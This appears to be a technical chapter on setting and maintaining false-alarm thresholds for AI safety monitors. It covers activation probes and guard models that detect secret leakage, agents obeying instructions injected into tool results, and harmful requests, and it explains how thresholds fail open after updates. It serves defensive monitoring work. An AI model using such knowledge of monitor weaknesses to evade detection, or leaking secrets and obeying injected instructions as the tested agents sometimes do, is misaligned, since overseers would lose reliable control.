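If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a recall of about 71 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate. That figure is only roughly comparable with the reported recall, because the false-positive limit applies to single turns and the recall to whole trajectories. The two recall percentages would fit 21 and 7 trajectories out of 37, which would make both estimates imprecise. Still, 38 percent of the falsifying trajectories scored between the two thresholds, so a small error in setting the threshold could have changed recall substantially.

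*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's hidden states as the model writes and can interrupt a harmful answer. Its developers set the threshold on held-out data so that at most 10 percent of safe texts triggered an alarm. On one set of harmful requests, the monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens for 64 percent of prompts with Qwen3-8B and 47 percent with Gemma 4. On another set, the figures were 68 and 74 percent. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether false alarms stayed within the 10 percent limit. The figures also aren't strictly recall, because a model may respond to a harmful request with a harmless refusal.

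### Counting alarms instead of interpolating

Published false-positive rates can be wrong, even though calculating one only requires counting the benign examples flagged at a given threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) audited DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that answer emails. DonkeyRail compares each reply with the emails the agent has retrieved and flags close matches, because a reply that copies a malicious instruction could pass it on to another agent. For one configuration, DonkeyRail's code reported a false-positive rate of 50.0 percent at a cutoff of 0.5. Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign examples, or 1.5 percent.

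The code had estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between two neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve. This configuration was a decision stump, a classifier that asks one yes-or-no question and so can return only two scores. Suppose those scores are 0 and 1, and 1.5 percent of benign examples score 1. A cutoff of 1 flags 1.5 percent of benign examples and a cutoff of 0 flags them all, so a straight line gives 51 percent at a cutoff of 0.5. But no example scores between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 flags the same examples as a cutoff of 1.

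All 21 published configurations had this error, and counting changed the false-positive rate of 19 of them. For a logistic classifier with many different scores, the rate fell only slightly, from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. The AUROC values did not change.

### How many benign examples a limit requires

Even when counted correctly, the false-positive rate in a sample can differ from the true rate. If an operator scores 1,000 benign inputs and sets the threshold so that exactly 50 exceed it, the true false-positive rate will be above 5 percent in about half of all such samples. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within the limit, the operator needs a stricter threshold and a minimum number of examples.

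Let t be the score that exactly 5 percent of all benign inputs exceed. Any threshold below t breaks the limit. Suppose the operator has m benign examples and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, so that only inputs above it trigger an alarm. This threshold is below t only if all m examples score below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, and if they are independent, the probability for all of them is 0.95ᵐ. The operator wants this to be at most 0.05:

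0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4

At least 59 independent benign examples are therefore necessary. With 58, the chance of breaking the limit is still 5.1 percent. For any limit α and tolerated chance of error δ, the minimum is

m ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − α)

| Limit on false positives | Minimum number of benign examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

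For small limits, the minimum is about 3 divided by the limit.

Using only the minimum number of benign examples reduces recall. The highest of 59 benign scores from the running detector is typically about 1.27. At that threshold, the true false-positive rate is only 1.2 percent and recall is 39 percent, compared with 64 percent at a true false-positive rate of 5 percent.

With more examples, the operator can use a lower score, such as the second-highest or the tenth-highest. The r-th highest score is below t exactly when fewer than r examples exceed t. The number that exceed t follows a binomial distribution, so the operator can look for the largest r that keeps this chance at or below 5 percent. For 100 examples and r = 2, it is

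0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.037

For r = 3 the chance is 0.118, so the threshold has to be the second-highest score. With 1,000 benign examples, the operator can use the 39th-highest score, which leaves 38 examples above the threshold instead of 50. Recall for the running detector is then typically about 59 percent.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same population as live traffic. In another part of Xiao's audit, neither condition held. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models and set a threshold for each model that none of its replies reached. If the 192 replies had been independent, this would have supported a limit of about 1.6 percent on the false alarm rate. On 192 new replies from each model, the thresholds produced 15 false alarms (8 percent) for one model and 69 (36 percent) for the other.

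The 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies to each. If replies to the same template tend to have similar scores, the sample is closer to 24 independent examples, which is too few to support even a 10 percent limit. The new replies also used different templates and source formats, so more replies to the old templates would not have solved the problem. The stricter threshold also caught fewer malicious replies. The model that sometimes passed on the malicious instruction did so in 19 replies, and DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at a cutoff of 0.5 but only 1 at the new threshold.

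### False alarms per call and per task

An agent may call its language model dozens of times during one task, and a monitor may score every call. If a harmless task has n calls and each has an independent probability p of triggering a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a task is 23 percent for 5 calls, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. If the calls aren't independent, the probability for n calls, each with a false alarm rate of p, can be as low as p, when either every call in a task raises a false alarm or none does. It can be as high as np, when no two false alarms fall in the same task. If np is greater than 1, the upper limit is 1.

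To keep the false alarm rate at 5 percent per task of ten independent calls, the operator must lower the rate per call to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51 percent. For the running detector, this raises the threshold from 0.64 to 1.57 and cuts recall on a single harmful call from 64 to about 29 percent. The operator can instead set the threshold using only the highest score from each harmless task. This accounts for any dependence between calls, but each task then counts as only one example.

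Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured false alarms both per call and per task. An agent based on the language model Qwen3-32B had a secret, such as an access token, and instructions not to share it. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Just before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe read its hidden states to predict whether the output would reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5 percent of calls in control episodes, in which nobody asked for the secret.

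On new episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82 percent. It flagged 5.5 percent of calls in episodes where the agent always refused, close to the intended rate. Only 24 percent of its alarms were correct, because just 38 of the 1,825 calls leaked the secret.

A typical refusing episode had 23 calls. At 5 percent per call, independent false alarms would affect 69 percent of such episodes. The actual figure was 59 percent, because alarms tended to occur in the same episodes. If each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the per-call rate of 5.5 percent determines the workload. If each alarm stops the agent, false alarms would interrupt 59 percent of the episodes in which the agent behaved correctly.

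Raghav also chose a stricter threshold that flagged only about one refusing episode in twenty. At this threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the leak. That result is optimistic because Raghav based the threshold on the test episodes themselves. When Raghav based it on the probe's training episodes instead, the probe flagged 29 percent of refusing test episodes rather than 5 percent. Operators therefore need benign examples that were not used in training to set the threshold.

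The benign examples also have to include the harmless behaviour that most resembles the harm. When the rules allowed the agent to share the secret, nearly every disclosure it made right after reading the secret still triggered an alarm. The control episodes contained no disclosures, so these false alarms could not show up in them. An operator whose agents often share information legitimately could see many more false alarms than the limit allows.

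Fixing the false-positive rate also lets us compare detectors whose scores mean different things. Raghav tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of "yes" to a question about a text. At a cutoff where Jev flagged 4.8 percent of calls in refusing episodes, it caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls, while the probe caught 31. Raghav had trained the probe, but not Jev, on labelled calls from the same scenarios. A simple word-based classifier trained on those calls ranked them almost as well as the probe (AUROC 0.96 versus 0.98), so most of the probe's advantage over Jev seems to come from training rather than access to hidden states.

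### Four tests with limits set in advance

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation probes stay within a false-alarm limit when the threshold is fixed beforehand. The four tasks were recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a language model will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction, and whether a web-browsing agent will fail at its task. Gao set limits of 5 and 10 percent, used the sample-size calculation above to find thresholds with 95 percent confidence, and applied them to separate test data.

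| Task | Benign units for setting the threshold | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit | Recall, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Web-agent failures | 23 | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

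The high-stakes requests had only 69 benign units, so the threshold for the 5 percent limit had to be the highest score among them. The resulting false-positive rate was well below the limit, so some of the recall was lost because the sample was small.

The web agent had only 23 benign units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10 percent limit on false alarms, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Listing this in a table as a false-positive rate of 0 percent would be misleading, because the monitor could not raise an alarm without a threshold.

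Small differences in AUROC again came with large differences in recall. On the high-stakes requests, a monitor that read only the text had an AUROC of 0.940 and a recall of 38 percent at the 5 percent limit. Combining it with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.957 and the recall to 64 percent. Gao had decided in advance that a usable monitor should reach a recall of 80 percent at both limits, and no monitor did.

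The probes did worst at predicting whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides such instructions in the results of the agent's tools. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case triggered the monitor, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did, so one case could count as both.

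A secondary probe, which averaged hidden states over the agent's whole input, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5 percent limit, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. The running detector has almost the same AUROC, 0.921, but its recall is 64 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

The two recall figures are not directly comparable, though, because the running detector's limit applies to single inputs, while Gao's applies to the highest score among a case's safe attempts. If every case had ten independent safe attempts and one unsafe attempt, a 5 percent limit per case would reduce the running detector's recall to 29 percent. With only 100 benign cases, the threshold has to be the second-highest of their maximum scores, which typically reduces recall further, to about 18 percent, or about 7 of the 38 cases. The unit of counting and the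 small sample therefore explain much of the contrast, but a detector with that recall would still be very unlikely to catch none of the cases, so the probe's unsafe attempts evidently did not score as high as the AUROC suggests.

Gao also recalculated the results for this benchmark with different numbers of attempts per case. At the 5 percent limit, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt and 2 of 38 with all ten. The monitor and its scores were the same in both calculations, but the first figure is especially uncertain because the sample is smaller.

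The 10 percent limit failed differently on these cases, where three monitors exceeded it. The main probe, which read only the last token, raised false alarms on 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7 percent), and the text-based and combined monitors each did so on 15 (20.0 percent). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the main probe would have had only a 0.17 percent chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets contained different tasks from the same benchmark, and this was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold. The averaging probe raised no false alarms at the 10 percent limit but caught only 4 of the 38 unsafe cases.

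An overall limit on false alarms doesn't protect every group of users equally. At the 5 percent limit, the text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent across all cases. Both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3 percent. Two alarms are too few to estimate that rate well, but an operator who looked only at the overall figure would have no reason to check the Slack tasks separately.

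These results don't show that activation probes are generally unsuitable for alarms. The test on malicious instructions covered one model and one kind of attack, with 38 unsafe cases, just short of the minimum of 40 Gao had set. On the high-stakes requests and the refusals, adding the probe to the text-based monitor clearly improved recall at the 5 percent limit.

Engineers can also train a detector for the range of false-positive rates they intend to use. Gao trained a version of the probe on the refusal data to rank well at false-positive rates between 0 and 10 percent. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent limit recall rose from 78 to 81 percent and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. A similar attempt for the 5 percent limit reduced recall from 72 to 57 percent. Gao had seen the test results before these experiments, so the improvement at 10 percent needs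 confirmation on new data.

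## Why a threshold set once stops holding

A threshold that flags 1 percent of benign prompts today may flag 3 percent next month, even if nobody has changed it. The false-positive rate depends on where the benign scores lie relative to the threshold, and those scores can shift when users send new kinds of input, an engineer rewords a guard model's classification instruction, or a company replaces the language model whose hidden states an activation probe reads. If only the share of harmful inputs changes, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and the operator only has to correct the intercept of the calibration map.

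### The same ranking with more false alarms

In the running example, a threshold of 1.33 limits false alarms to 1 percent of benign inputs. Suppose a change adds 0.5 to every score. The average benign score rises from −1 to −0.5, which is 1.83 standard deviations below the threshold instead of 2.33, so the false alarm rate rises to 3.4 percent. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.921.

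| Original limit | Threshold | False-positive rate after the shift | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 12.6% | 64% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.33 | 3.4% | 37% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 2.09 | 0.5% | 14% | 28% |

The shift multiplies the false-positive rate by 2.5 when the threshold was set for a 5 percent limit on that rate, and by almost 5 when it was set for a 0.1 percent limit. Strict thresholds are more sensitive because a normal curve falls proportionally faster farther from its mean.

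A downward shift is harder to notice because users rarely complain about missing alarms. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, subtracting 0.5 from every score cuts that rate to 0.24 percent but also lowers recall from 37 to 20 percent. Widening the spread by multiplying every score by 1.25 doubles the false-positive rate to 2.0 percent, even though the AUROC stays at 0.921.

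### New inputs

Guard models were less well calibrated on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, and some of Gao's monitors exceeded their false-alarm limits on new tasks from the same benchmark. Weng and colleagues measured how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit on a different benchmark. For each of their seven image-and-text models, they chose a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of the safe training examples in UnsafeBench, a collection of images. They then applied each threshold to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with written requests.

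They scored each input in three ways: by averaging the scores from 15 wordings of the instruction, by using the wording with the lowest log loss in training, and by using the wording with the highest recall under the limit. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Score | False positives, UnsafeBench | Recall, UnsafeBench | False positives, HoliSafe-Bench | Recall, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
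| Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Wording with lowest log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Wording with highest recall | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The false-positive rate stayed approximately within the limit on new images from the same benchmark, but it was more than three times the limit on the other benchmark.

The averages hide large differences between models. With the wording chosen for recall, the rate on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 1.1 percent for Llama 3.2 to 30.5 percent for the largest Qwen model. MiniCPM-V's rate fell from 5.4 percent on UnsafeBench to 1.4 percent on HoliSafe-Bench, while its recall fell from 25.7 to 7.9 percent. An operator therefore can't allow for new inputs just by setting a stricter limit in advance, because that would reduce recall even further for models like MiniCPM-V.

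Calibrating the scores on UnsafeBench did not stop the false-positive rate from rising on HoliSafe-Bench. With or without a calibration map, the averaged scores had a false-positive rate of 6.0 percent on UnsafeBench and 17.4 percent on HoliSafe-Bench. This is expected, because the best map for all seven models was Platt scaling, which keeps the scores in the same order. When Weng and colleagues chose a single wording together with its calibration map, the rates were 5.1 and 19.5 percent.

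The two benchmarks differ in their inputs and labels, and the instructions also changed slightly. HoliSafe-Bench labels the combination of image and request, and the instructions had to mention both. The results show that a threshold can fail on another benchmark, but not how much each change contributed.

### A reworded instruction

Rewording the instruction can change the scores even when the inputs stay the same, as it did across the 15 wordings in the same study. Some wordings asked for only a one-letter verdict, while others allowed a short explanation after it. Most of the variance, 87 percent, came from differences among wordings that allowed the same kind of answer, rather than from the difference in format.

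The models were wrong most often on the inputs whose scores varied most across wordings. Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate on HoliSafe-Bench, averaged over the wordings, was 15 percent for the tenth of inputs with the most stable scores and 53 percent for the tenth with the least stable. An operator could use this variation to find inputs whose verdicts may depend on the wording. But Weng and colleagues found that it was generally no better than simpler measures of uncertainty for deciding which verdicts to withhold.

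Rewording a language model's instructions can greatly change how often it raises false alarms. Weng and colleagues cite a test in which Hu paraphrased the moderation policy given to language models. The false-alarm rate changed by as much as 48 percentage points, although the more common type of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Because the instruction is effectively part of the detector, an engineer who edits it needs a new threshold even if the model's weights are the same.

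### A replaced language model

An activation probe depends on another model's hidden states, which change when a developer updates that model. Shire and Kim tested this on public language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on one model, set a threshold to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, and applied the same probes and threshold to the model's successor. They made 18 comparisons over 16 updates, because they tested two of the updates on two safety datasets each. The prompts were the same before and after each update. For each comparison, they trained five probes and randomly split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

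A detector counts as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less. By this standard, detectors failed closed in 10 of the 18 comparisons and open in one.

The largest rise was between the base version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, and the version trained to follow instructions. On one dataset, the false-positive rate went from 1.01 to 15.12 percent and recall from 39.6 to 79.1 percent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. No AUROC change in the 18 comparisons, up or down, was larger than this drop of 0.0058.

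The running detector has an AUROC of 0.921, close to that of the Mistral probe. Adding 1.3 to all its scores while keeping the same threshold would raise its false-positive rate from 1 to 15 percent and its recall from 37 to 83 percent, without changing its AUROC.

The threshold failed open between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, which an operator watching only the number of false alarms might have taken for an improvement, but recall dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. The AUROC again hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

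Shire and Kim also applied an existing test that classifies a probe as outdated if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. None of the 18 probes met either condition. The test was designed to find probes that no longer rank prompts well, and these still did.

### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

The study had two phases, with very different results.

| | First phase | Second phase |
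|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 9 | 9 |
| Typical update | Base model to instruction-following model | New version or further training of an instruction-following model |
| Input to the model | Bare prompt | Prompt in the model's chat format, with one exception |
| Failed closed | 8 | 2 |
| Failed open | 0 | 1 |
| Stayed between half and double | 1 | 6 |

The study can't establish that teaching a base model to follow instructions disrupts a probe more than later updates do, because the input format changed along with the kind of update. In the first phase, even the instruction-following models received prompts without the markers and system text used in their training. The probes also averaged hidden states over the whole input in the first phase but only over the user's message in the second. Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the second phase's updates before seeing its results, but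 they didn't do this for the first phase.

In the second phase, both comparisons that failed closed involved a change of format. One went from the bare text of a base model to a chat format, and the other added a default block of system text. When Shire and Kim used the hidden state at the last position instead of an average, neither failed closed. This shows that the outcome depends on how the probe reads the model, though it doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the alternative also used newly selected layers.

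The number of failures also depends on the false-alarm limit. With the threshold set for 5 percent instead of 1 percent, five of the 18 comparisons failed closed and one failed open. Another five had failed closed at 1 percent but no longer did. Their false-alarm rates were 2.1 to 3.2 times the original at the 1 percent threshold and 1.6 to 1.8 times at the 5 percent threshold. A looser limit reduces the relative change, as it does for the running detector, but can still produce more extra false alarms.

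A short fine-tune can throw off a threshold as much as a longer one, so its length is no reason to skip a check. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer answers, and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 with Alpaca, averaged over the layers they tested. After 100 steps, the factor for PKU-SafeRLHF was about 5. The safety data may have moved the hidden states of benign prompts towards those of harmful ones, but this is only a possible explanation because the study used one model and one training run per setting.

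### Estimating the new rate from the mean and spread

Most of these changes in the false-positive rate come from two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Shire and Kim tested this by rescaling the old benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones, an old score x becomes

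μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

They then counted how many rescaled scores reached the old threshold and compared the resulting change in the false-positive rate with the actual change. The two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase. Matching only the mean gave that level of agreement in 46, so the spread matters as well.

The 57 cases make the method look slightly better than it is, because in 41 of the 63 combinations the false-positive rate had changed by no more than a factor of 1.5. In the other 22, rescaling the scores came within a factor of 1.5 of the new false-positive rate in 17 cases, and matching the mean alone did so in 9. The calculation also uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains a change already measured but does not predict one.

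As a practical check, Shire and Kim estimate the new rate from a separate, stored set of benign prompts. They assume that the scores are normal, so the estimated false-positive rate at a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. They divide this by the same estimate for the old scores and flag the update if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the running detector after the shift of 0.5, the estimate is 1 − Φ((1.33 + 0.5)/1), or 3.4 percent. The ratio is 3.4, so the check flags the change.

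They compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. A combination counted as damaged if its false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in either direction.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC drop or low AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 10.2% |
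| Count of alarms on stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Test for any change in the scores' distribution | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any change in the distribution of scores, raises many unnecessary warnings because scores far below the threshold can change without affecting any alarms. The estimate and the count perform about equally well. Counting is the more natural choice because it doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, but the estimate can be a useful second check when few benign prompts score above the threshold.

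Even a count can be wrong because of chance. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign examples needed. To measure a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95 percent confidence, an operator needs

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Measuring a rate of 1 percent to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 benign prompts, and a rate of 0.1 percent takes 64,000. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 1 percent, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6 percent. With a sample of that size, you can detect a rise to 15 percent, but you can't reliably distinguish a rate that has doubled from one that has risen by half.

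### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can keep the same probe, score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 percent of them. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair works only if the operator can trust that the stored prompts are benign, resemble live traffic and are safe from tampering.

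Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the reset threshold gave a recall of 35.1 percent, compared with 39.6 percent before the update. In the running example, if every score rises by 0.5, the reset moves the threshold from 1.33 to 1.83 and recall returns to 37 percent. If only the benign scores rise by 0.5, the false-positive rate at the old threshold again rises to 3.4 percent and the reset threshold is again 1.83, but recall falls to 20 percent. The benign scores are identical in the two cases, so harmful examples are needed to tell which one has occurred.

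Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes resetting every possible threshold at once. At each release of a detector, an engineer fits a map from raw scores to false-positive rates on benign data, then converts the rates to a fixed scale. A published score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 0.5 to 0.1 percent and 0.7 to 0.01 percent. Users can then keep their cutoffs when the raw scores change. A cutoff of 0.5 on this scale flags one benign input in 1,000. It does not mean that an input scoring 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of being harmful.

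Berlin tested the map on a credit-card fraud detector, fitting the map on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on 139,315 others. The false-positive rate was 1.02 percent at a score of 0.3, 0.1005 percent at 0.5, and 0.0093 percent at 0.7, though the last figure rests on only 13 false alarms. The test used one detector and random parts of one dataset, so it shows that the map is accurate when the data don't change. It doesn't show whether the scale stays accurate over successive releases, or whether a chatbot's benign traffic is stable enough for it.

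### What to check after a change

The right check depends on what has changed.

| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | Calibration map |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction or language model | Rescore stored benign inputs | Rescore stored harmful inputs | Refit on rescored inputs of both kinds |
| New kinds of input | Label and score recent benign inputs | Label and score recent harmful inputs | Refit on recent labelled inputs |
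| Different share of harmful inputs only | No change | No change | Correct the intercept |

Stored inputs can't reveal a change in traffic, because an unchanged detector gives them the same scores however much the live inputs have changed. An operator therefore needs to recount false alarms at regular intervals on fresh samples of traffic, as well as after every change to the detector, including changes to the system text or chat format. A change of hardware probably matters much less. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, the false-positive rate differed by at most 0.3 percent of its value.

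A recount should include benign inputs that resemble harmful ones, because an overall count can miss a rise in false positives among them. After the switch from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini in the study, the overall false-positive rate rose by only 17 percent, well within the limits for an undamaged probe. But the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe but alarmingly worded prompts.

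Measuring recall requires a set of labelled harmful inputs kept out of both training and the choice of threshold. With 100 such inputs and a recall of 37 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a fall from 74 to 37 percent, but not a fall of 5 points. Comparing results on the same inputs before and after a change reduces the noise, because the operator can see which verdicts changed.

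The calibration map needs its own check, even after the operator resets the threshold. At a base rate of 1 percent, the running detector's correct logit is 2s − 4.6 for a raw score s. If every score rises by 0.5, the correct logit becomes 2s − 5.6. An operator who resets the threshold to 1.83 but keeps the old map will get the intended number of false alarms but will tell reviewers that an input at the threshold has a 28 percent chance of being harmful, when the true chance is 12.5 percent.

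If the cutoff comes from the costs of errors, refitting the map also moves the threshold on the raw scores. For example, the raw threshold for a 4.8 percent chance of harm rises from 0.80 to 1.30. If the cutoff comes from a limit on false positives, the operator has to reset it separately, using benign inputs, because correct probabilities don't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

### What can be learned without new labels

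After a detector changes, an operator can rescore stored benign inputs to get the new false-positive rate and stored harmful inputs to get recall on known attacks, without labelling anything new. Neither result applies to kinds of input that the stored sets don't contain.

Unlabelled live traffic is harder to interpret. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are harmful and the running detector, at its 1 percent threshold, flags 1.4 percent of all traffic. If this share doubles to 2.8 percent, harmful inputs may have risen from 1 to 5 percent of traffic. But the same increase would occur if every score had risen by 0.34 and the share of harmful inputs had not changed. The operator should keep the threshold in the first case and raise it in the second, but can't tell from the number of alarms which case applies.

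One repair that needs no labels moves the threshold so that the detector flags the same share of live traffic as before the update. Shire and Kim found that this worked well when 1 percent of traffic was harmful both before and after, with false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose from 1 to 5 percent, the repair raised the threshold too far. On one of their two datasets, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and recall fell to between 20.5 and 22.9 percent. In the running example, the same mistake would reduce recall from 37 to 22 percent when attacks became five times as common.

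Probabilities have the same problem. Shire and Kim cite work on probes that predict a model's errors, which found that no calibration map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right after every update. An operator can sometimes rely on an assumption, such as that every score has shifted by the same amount, but needs labelled examples to check it. For a detector with a strict limit on false alarms, a random sample of traffic would contain few inputs near the threshold, so it is more efficient to label extra inputs from that range and weight them by how often such inputs occur in live traffic.
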